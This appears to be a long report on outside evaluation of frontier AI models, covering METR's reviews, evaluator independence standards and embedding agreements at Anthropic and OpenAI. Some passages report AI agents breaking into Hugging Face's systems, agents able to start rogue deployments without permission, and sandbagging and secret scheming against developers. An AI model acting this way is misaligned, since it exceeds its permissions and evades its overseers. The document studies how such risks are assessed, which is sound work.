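| Teams | Expected average | Standard deviation of the average | Typical error | Chance the average is below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 6.0 points | 16.2 points | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 4.2 points | 15.6 points | 88% |
| 10 | 25% | 1.9 points | 15.1 points | 99.6% |

Ten teams are barely more accurate than one and more likely to wrongly clear the model. Their close agreement would also make the wrong answer look well established.

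Letting one of two teams fine-tune the model would help more than adding eight teams with the old access. If the training restores the lost ability without teaching the model the test, that team's estimate will centre on 40%, and the organiser will see a gap of about 15 points between the teams that needs explaining. The average of the two estimates would still be too low, at 32.5%. A real success shows that the model can do a task, so the organiser should usually take the higher estimate after checking that the successes are real.

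### Joint testing by government institutes

The government bodies in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run at least three joint exercises. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

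The third joint exercise tested AI agents, as Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. One half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Members translated the tasks into eight languages, Singapore ran the main tests, and people in the participating countries judged the results. France and South Korea also ran their own variations. The UK led the other half, which covered cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

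The institutes were dividing up the work and studying methods, so the exercise did not produce several independent estimates of the same ability. It did show which choices matter most when teams test the same model. The cybersecurity tests used two unnamed models and two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, InterCode and the harder Cybench. The choice of benchmark affected scores more than anything else the institutes varied. The better model succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on InterCode and 10.5% on Cybench. Rewriting its instructions lowered its InterCode score to about 62%, but neither this change nor removing a single tool had a significant effect in the main analysis.

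Two teams that share a benchmark and write their own prompts may agree closely, even if the benchmark is a poor guide to the ability they are assessing. A team that chose its own tasks would provide a more independent check.

The exercise also showed the value of testing whether a token limit explains a model's failures. The better model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit to 5 million tokens hardly improved its score. Seah and colleagues concluded that the model was using its tokens unproductively. Newer models have gained much more from larger limits, so this result may not apply to them.

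The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) expects agreement on methods to make evaluations easier to compare. However, teams that use the same methods can all make the same mistake. The network partly avoids this problem by asking evaluators to score outputs in the same way while letting them adapt prompts and settings to each model. Teams could go further by sharing a scoring rule and a definition of the ability being tested but choosing their tasks separately.

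### Why two advocates might beat one neutral investigator

Courts use opposed teams even though neither side's lawyer tries to be neutral. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when people with a stake in a decision will reveal what they know. In the paper's model, the parties can hide evidence but cannot fake it.

A well-informed and sceptical reader may not need competing parties. A reader who knows what evidence a company holds and what the company wants can treat silence or vagueness as bad news. The company then has a reason to disclose anything better than the reader's worst guess. For example, Anthropic said in August that progress had sped up by "less than 2". A reader who knew that Anthropic had an exact figure behind this statement could have guessed that it was close to 2, as METR later found.

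Hearing from several parties does not generally protect readers who lack this knowledge, but competition can make up for their ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In one version of this condition, summarised by the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. Rival AI developers may not meet this condition. They compete for customers, but none gains by telling a regulator that models like its own could help someone build a weapon.

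*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) deals with evidence that someone still has to find. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out a simple version of the model in *Advocates*. The decision-maker cannot verify how hard anyone searched and can base payment only on the resulting decision.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model with standard safeguards. It would add safeguards given evidence of danger and remove some given evidence of harmlessness. If both kinds of evidence turn up, they cancel out and the developer keeps its plan. A search for either kind costs K and has a 30% chance of finding something.

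A single investigator who searches both sides changes the plan with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, compared with 30% for searching only one side. The second search adds only 12 percentage points to the investigator's chance of being paid, because finding something on both sides leaves the plan unchanged. To make that search worthwhile, the reward for a change must be at least K/0.12, or about 8.3K. At that minimum reward, the investigator earns 3.5K on average for work that costs 2K.

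With two advocates, each looks for one kind of evidence and is paid only if the plan moves in the direction they argue for. An advocate who searches is paid 21% of the time, and one who doesn't search is never paid. If searching costs K, a reward of K/0.21, or about 4.8K, is enough to cover it, so the two advocates together cost 2K on average.

If each search finds something with probability x, the neutral investigator costs 2Kx/(1 − 2x) more than the two advocates. If x is one half or more, no payment tied to the decision can induce one investigator to search both sides.

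### When one side controls the model

In this model, both advocates can search. But AI developers control access to their systems, so an outside advocate may have little chance of finding anything. If restricted access cuts that chance from 30% to 3%, the reward needed to make the search worthwhile rises tenfold, to about 48K. The theory's recommendation therefore does not apply to a contest between a developer with the system's weights and an outsider with a week of queries.

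The version by Beniers and colleagues assumes that advocates cannot hide what they find, but a developer can leave an awkward internal result out of its report. The developer may also make the final decision about release, in which case one of the advocates is also the judge.

The contest would be uneven even with equal access, because a model's success is stronger evidence about its capabilities than its failure is. Paying an advocate for successes also gives that advocate a reason to accept doubtful ones.

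Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that adding more parties can leave the reader worse off when disclosing evidence takes money or effort, because each party may disclose less if it expects others to disclose more. Two evaluators could each publish less because they expect the other to publish the difficult, detailed report.

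### Team B and the devil's advocate

In 1976 the CIA, then led by George H. W. Bush, gave outsiders access to its intelligence on the Soviet Union and let them write estimates to compete with those of its own analysts. The group on Soviet strategic aims, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. The organisers chose members with a more pessimistic view of Soviet intentions than the one in the official estimates. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking military superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war.

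Some of Team B's forecasts were badly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was less than half that. It also found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without sound, and suggested that this might mean such a system was already in use. If a lack of evidence can count as evidence of a hidden capability, no observation can count against the capability's existence. An evaluator who treats every failure by a model as possible sandbagging risks making the same mistake.

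Team B's defenders argue that its main job was to challenge the assumption that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. They also point out that in the 1960s the Soviet Union built missiles faster than the CIA had expected. Both points support asking for a second opinion. But the CIA later found that its estimates from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s had overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces, so Team B was wrong to push for higher estimates of that pace.

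A Senate committee objected that the panel represented only part of the range of informed opinion. No third team argued that the official estimates were too high. In AI, inviting only evaluators who expect danger, or only those who doubt it, would create the same imbalance.

Team B's members believed what they argued. An organiser without a sincere opponent can appoint a devil's advocate, but experiments suggest that this works less well. In an experiment published in 2002 by the psychologist Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 201 employees and managers made decisions in groups of three. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that groups came up with more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with a devil's advocate.

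These discussions were short, and an AI team given months and a model to test might become much more committed to its side. The experiment on forensic experts shows that assigning people a side can easily bias their judgement, but it is less clear that doing so makes them search harder for evidence. An organiser should therefore recruit people who already disagree, where possible.

### Reviewing another team's case

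A reviewer starts with a written argument and may never run the model. This resembles the arrangement Beniers and colleagues recommend, in which one side searches first and the other responds. When both search at the same time, a side may give up after its opponent has found something, because the best it can then do is restore the original plan. Taking turns makes it cheaper to keep both sides working, but the decision takes longer or each side gets less time to search.

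METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports this way. In the 2025 pilot, METR saw drafts and obtained further evidence from Anthropic, and the report and the review went through several revisions (METR, 2025). Anthropic's own stress-testing team also reviewed the report. METR still had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and its methods would not have worked against a developer determined to game the review.

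The February 2026 report claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was the survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) breaks this case into individual claims. For each claim, it rates the information and the reasoning separately from METR's agreement with the claim.

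The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people could have chosen it while putting the chance at 45%, so that answer would hardly show that the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 first gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only the unwelcome answers can bias a survey, just as rechecking only failed runs can bias a score. The survey's wording may also have nudged people, since it introduced the key question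 as being about abilities "we don't expect to see".

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had been given only the evidence in the original report. A reviewer with no tests of its own would have had to reject the conclusion or accept a weak argument for it.

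The review process can also change the document under review, and without the earlier version, readers cannot tell what the reviewer caught. METR therefore published one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that allowed for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, such as an accurate count of the survey answers. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

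A review of this kind takes time and depends on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic supplied unpublished evidence and could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. METR took about seven weeks, and its conclusions did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which was stronger than the models in the report. METR's review also left out the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not used it. METR still reviewed parts of that report.

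### Agreeing on the test first

Reviewers and opposed teams can keep arguing after seeing the results, because each side can say that the other ran the wrong test. OpenAI and ARC Prize argued this way over the harness for ARC-AGI-3. In an adversarial collaboration, both sides design the test together and write down in advance what each possible result would mean, to prevent such disputes.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, organised an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in 2023. It brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The sceptics were mostly forecasters with strong records on other subjects. Neither group moved much towards the other. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

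The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, they expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point. They could agree on a useful capability test, but most of their disagreement was about what would happen over the following decades.

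Narrower disputes are more likely to be settled. For example, METR and Ord disagree over how much of Anthropic's speed-up was a one-off gain from Mythos. They could agree now on which index to use, which future models to include, how long to wait and what result would count against each side.

Both sides would need data on Anthropic's unreleased models to run that test promptly, and Anthropic decides who sees it. Evaluators have called on developers to embed several outside organisations, which could let each side check the data itself.

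## Payment, access and publication rights for outside evaluators

An embedded evaluator sees far more than an outsider who can query the model for a week, but it works in the developer's offices and on the developer's computers. The terms the two sides agree on before the work starts largely determine how much the developer can influence the evaluator's findings.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter on those terms from a network of testing organisations. It appeared on 18 September, days after the heads of several AI companies had spoken in favour of embedding outsiders, and sets five conditions:

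1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. AI developers do not own or govern them, or do other significant business with them.
2. Developers embed several organisations with expertise in different risks, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the developer's staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Developers get a limited time to redact, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
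4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on keeping their funding in such cases.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior staff who do comparable work inside the company, except to data belonging to customers and other outsiders, and can talk to staff one to one.

More than 200 people have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Some signatories run organisations that could get the work, so they have an interest in these terms too.

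### The influence each term limits

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. The Gujarat experiment addressed this by assigning auditors at random, but none of the five conditions requires that. The letter relies instead on having several evaluators, since a developer can't count on all of them being sympathetic. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also proposes standardising the terms of engagement, so that developers gain less by shopping around.

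Payment rules limit the developer's control over an evaluator's income. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. A ban on rewards for favourable findings would not have covered those fees, so the letter's ban on other business is important. Even an evaluator paid a flat fee still hopes for the next contract. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

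An evaluator who is free to publish anything can still miss a danger if the developer keeps it out of scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to adjust the scope when they find something unexpected. OpenAI describes its outside capability testing as open-ended, with each team applying its own methods. But the Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which lets the developer decide when to have one.

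Access determines how much an evaluator has to take on trust. Private conversations with staff matter as well as documents, because an evaluator can ask only for records it knows exist, and staff may mention others.

Staff may also own shares in the developer or hope to work there. Disclosure lets readers judge these ties. Brundage and colleagues would add cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. A delay before auditors test a former employer weakens loyalties and grudges, and having to wait before joining a company they have tested gives them less reason to be lenient in the hope of a job there.

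Redaction gives a developer control over what the public learns. A developer that may remove only customers' names can hide little about a model's abilities, but one that may remove anything confidential could withhold nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. If the evaluator is allowed to say that material is missing and whether its conclusions depend on that material, readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. A time limit on the developer's review stops it from delaying a report until the model is obsolete.

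Protection against retaliation is the hardest of these terms to write into a contract. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith, which would address lawsuits but not the loss of access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A contract can stop a developer from ending the current evaluation early, but it is much harder to make the developer invite the same team back for its next model.

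### A checklist and a scale of assurance

The Forum had already published a more formal standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. Transluce, the non-profit research group that founded and chairs the Forum, calls it "a standard and checklist for independent third-party AI evaluations" on its *Governance* page.

Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. One checklist item is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or its direct competitors. According to the Forum, early users of AEF-1 include METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

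AEF-1 concerns the conditions under which an evaluator works. Brundage and colleagues address a different question, which is how confident a reader can be in the result. They propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What auditors examine and how much they take on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for leading developers |
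| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with enough evidence to rule out any deception that would matter | Not yet feasible |

No audit that was feasible in January could rule out serious deception by the company being audited. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which assumed that OpenAI's assurances were true, is typical of the lower levels of audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change, so that people don't rely on a report about one model for reassurance about its successor.

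### Loopholes in AEF-1

In late November, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) questioned whether the Forum's twelve members were independent at all. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Under METR's own policy, the test for a conflict is whether a reasonable outsider who knew its full details would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman suggests applying that test to an imaginary case with oil companies in place of AI developers.

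People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He replied with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), about what he sees as loopholes in the standard.

An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully say that they do not work there now. During METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Another METR researcher, Tom Cunningham, had left OpenAI before he contributed to a METR report that covered the company, and that report's checklist does not mention his old job. The journal PNAS, by contrast, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before submission.

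AEF-1 also bars a developer from controlling the evaluator that tests it, but does not bar the developer's rivals from doing so. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that tests Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed OpenAI's stake. The closest real case is Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and it became one of OpenAI's assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that nothing public suggests Anthropic controls Goodfire. The open letter is stricter and rules out ownership or governance by any leading AI developer.

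His other three objections concern personal ties, donors' stakes and future access. He imagines an evaluator who has given his shares in an AI company to his sister. A charity set up by one of the company's investors funds the evaluator's work, and the evaluator fears that he would lose a job offer and any further invitations if he wrote a critical report. No specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

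The objection about timing is the strongest and the easiest to meet, since the Forum could add a look-back period and a question about job offers. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks at Anthropic is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR volunteered information that the checklist did not require. Another evaluator could follow AEF-1 without disclosing such talks.

The effect of donors' stakes on findings is harder to predict, because some donors may want reassuring results and others alarming ones. Defenders of the evaluators point out that expertise is scarce, that financial regulators also hire from the industry they supervise, and that a connection is not evidence that anyone changed a finding. The last point is true of any single connection, but outsiders rarely see how an evaluator reached its judgements, so they have reason to take a dense network of connections into account.

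David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also doubts that METR is independent of Anthropic. According to the French technology site Clubic, critics point to Anthropic's links with the AI safety movement from which METR came. METR replies that it takes no funding from the large AI developers, though it accepts free access to their models. METR's finding that Anthropic's risk report understated the company's acceleration is evidence against favouritism, but the two organisations could still share assumptions that lead both to overestimate the same danger.

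### Four developers and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

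METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, over which the companies had no right of approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments. The report concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

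A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not disclose the company's involvement. If six companies had joined and the two with the most worrying results had left, the public would have read about the other four without knowing that any others had taken part. The option to leave also gave each company leverage over METR during the work.

METR acknowledged several weaknesses in its pilot. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so readers were not told that some interesting supporting details had been removed. It needed good relations with the companies, which affected both the design of the pilot and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies. METR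 stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is often good practice, but if evaluators leave out only the unflattering ones, the report will favour the companies.

Even so, the terms were better than METR had often been given. A month later, its post on GPT-5.6 Sol was still subject to a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team, as METR stated at the top of the post.

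### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first detailed arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

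Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports, quoting from Anthropic's announcement, that Anthropic staff can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Anthropic's redaction rights are narrower here than in METR's acceleration assessment, where it could redact any non-public information.

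METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest level. For now, Anthropic can therefore block publication of an outside review of one of the most serious risks in the report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review.

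Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes simulated attacks and tests of safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase, although it lists financial independence among the qualities an evaluator needs. Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay.

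Accenture is also a business partner. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. The arrangement conflicts with the letter's first condition, which rules out other significant business. Accenture has many other clients, so it may depend less on this fee than a small non-profit would. But a damaging report could hurt their joint business, much as a critical audit of Enron would have put Arthur Andersen's consulting fees at risk.

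Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. The teams also differ in size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. A team with employee-level access must design its own tests while keeping up with as many documents as an employee receives. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, by contrast, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

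### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on his thezvi blog.

A six-person Apollo team is working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access, and can query versions of the model saved during training and read monitoring records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will help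 monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This first phase concerns alignment and safeguards, so it may not produce a new estimate of what OpenAI's models can do. The four assessors also have largely separate tasks, so most findings will come from a single team, with no second estimate to compare them with.

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Payment | Redaction and publication |
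|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Best internal models, raw reasoning and non-public information from four companies | Assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 | None; free access and tokens | Companies approved each use of their information but not the report |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's; no customer data, privileged material or architecture | Announced 15 October; no end date given | None; free model access | No veto; redactions in fixed categories, which METR can criticise |
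| SecureBio at Anthropic | What one chapter of a risk report requires | Until the review ends | Not stated | Anthropic must approve |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Still under negotiation when announced | First phase of a five-year investment | Anthropic pays | Still under negotiation; Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Four months | Not stated | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
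| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, outputs and monitoring records from one training run | First phase | None; free access and tokens | OpenAI redacts confidential material; METR can disclose major redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved | First phase | Not stated | OpenAI redacts confidential material; Transluce can disclose major redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | First phase | Not stated | Publishes findings as work proceeds; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

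Critics soon objected that these terms gave evaluators much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so that employee can't raise a serious concern with Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

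When Apollo learns something from an OpenAI employee, it can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This rule keeps rumours and honest mistakes out of the report, but it gives OpenAI the most control over facts that Apollo cannot verify from documents, perhaps because nobody wrote them down.

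The magazine Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team. It also points to a footnote in which OpenAI says METR's study will be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

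OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work, but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. On the published terms he is right, because the assessors need permission to speak to staff and few employees do. The programme is still a large improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days on site, a total of 18 working days. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months,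 they will spend about 500 working days.

### Editorial control and trade secrets

Anthropic's Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators.

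Anthropic said this description did not fit all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators until it had built a working relationship with them. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can say whether it made major redactions.

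These replies resolve only part of the dispute. Reuters saw one contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If nearly everything an embedded team learns is confidential, that clause can give the developer much the same power over publication as a right to approve the full text.

AI companies have real reasons for secrecy. Some details could help people misuse a model. An evaluator that works for several developers could also carry trade secrets between them, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

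Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks by separating their teams. METR (2026) allows only the researchers on an evaluation to see an unreleased model's output and refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the work of the team embedded there.

The negotiators also discussed stricter measures. Developers' staff could watch embedded teams, or evaluators embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets, but employees may be less candid with evaluators when a colleague is watching. An exclusivity rule that covered whole organisations would also prevent the few experienced evaluators from comparing companies.

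Some readers can be given the full evidence even when the public can't. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. When Anthropic published a redacted report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and judged the redactions against four criteria. Readers still had to trust METR, but they no longer had to rely on Anthropic alone for assurance that the redactions were harmless.

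Evaluators may hold back even when no one can veto their report. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. They had planned a two-day visit, but found gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions.

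On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers. AFP's *OpenAI Says It Fired 3 Staffers For Mishandling "Sensitive" Info* quotes its statement that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Part of the case concerned work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that all three were on OpenAI's safety team and had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The BBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’* reports that they were not dismissed for raising safety concerns.

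OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three dismissed employees leaked trade secrets or gave an evaluator information it needed. Any company would enforce its confidentiality rules, and an evaluator that received material improperly could lose developers' trust. But the dismissals may make other employees more cautious with evaluators, even in conversations that the rules allow. Clear written permission to speak to embedded teams would help both sides, because staff would know in advance what they could share.

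### Unearned reassurance

Some critics think evaluations of this kind do more harm than good. Developers take part voluntarily, and these agreements do not oblige them to delay or restrict a model after a bad result. Developers can also publicise good results and dispute bad ones. The public may also assume that an evaluator inside a company has authority over it and would warn people if anything were wrong.

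The critics' deeper objection is that the burden of proof falls on the wrong party. If a system might be catastrophically dangerous, they argue, its developer should have to show that it is safe. At present, outsiders with limited access have to show that it is dangerous, and development continues if they fail. The critics also argue that evaluation work draws talented people away from campaigns for binding rules.

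Supporters reply that lawmakers can more easily require outside evaluations once competent evaluators and tested methods exist. American drug regulation developed in stages, and manufacturers did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. The two sides disagree mainly about whether voluntary evaluations help bring about stronger rules or replace them, and a few months of embedded work cannot settle that. Evaluations also do not always reassure the public. The Frontier Risk Report publicly stated that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments.

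Tests can also reassure people too much. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, adds that results vary more as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents working together.

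Limited time makes an embedded team more likely to miss serious problems. Suppose three of a developer's incident records reveal a serious problem, and the team has time to read only a random fifth of the records. The chance that it misses all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. Selecting records carefully would improve the odds only if the developer's labels point to the right ones.

Teams can cover more material by having AI read for them, as the Hugging Face investigators did. The investigators warned that their AI agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An evaluator can at least report how much its staff read, how much they left to AI and what they could not examine. Apollo has committed to listing the questions it could not assess at OpenAI.

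## What laws and public bodies require of evaluators

A company that gives an evaluator good terms this year can offer worse ones next year. A law could remove that choice, but most of the rules so far either apply only to those who volunteer or regulate evaluators without requiring anyone to hire them. Illinois is an exception because it requires yearly outside audits from 2028. The American entries in this table mostly follow Kalkar and colleagues' October 2026 survey of the field. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most advanced models.

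| Rule | Status | Who must undergo outside evaluation | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Signatories with the most advanced models, with two exceptions | Developer chooses; no rule on fees, but the evaluator cannot depend on the developer financially | Developer, which explains its choice to the EU's AI Office |
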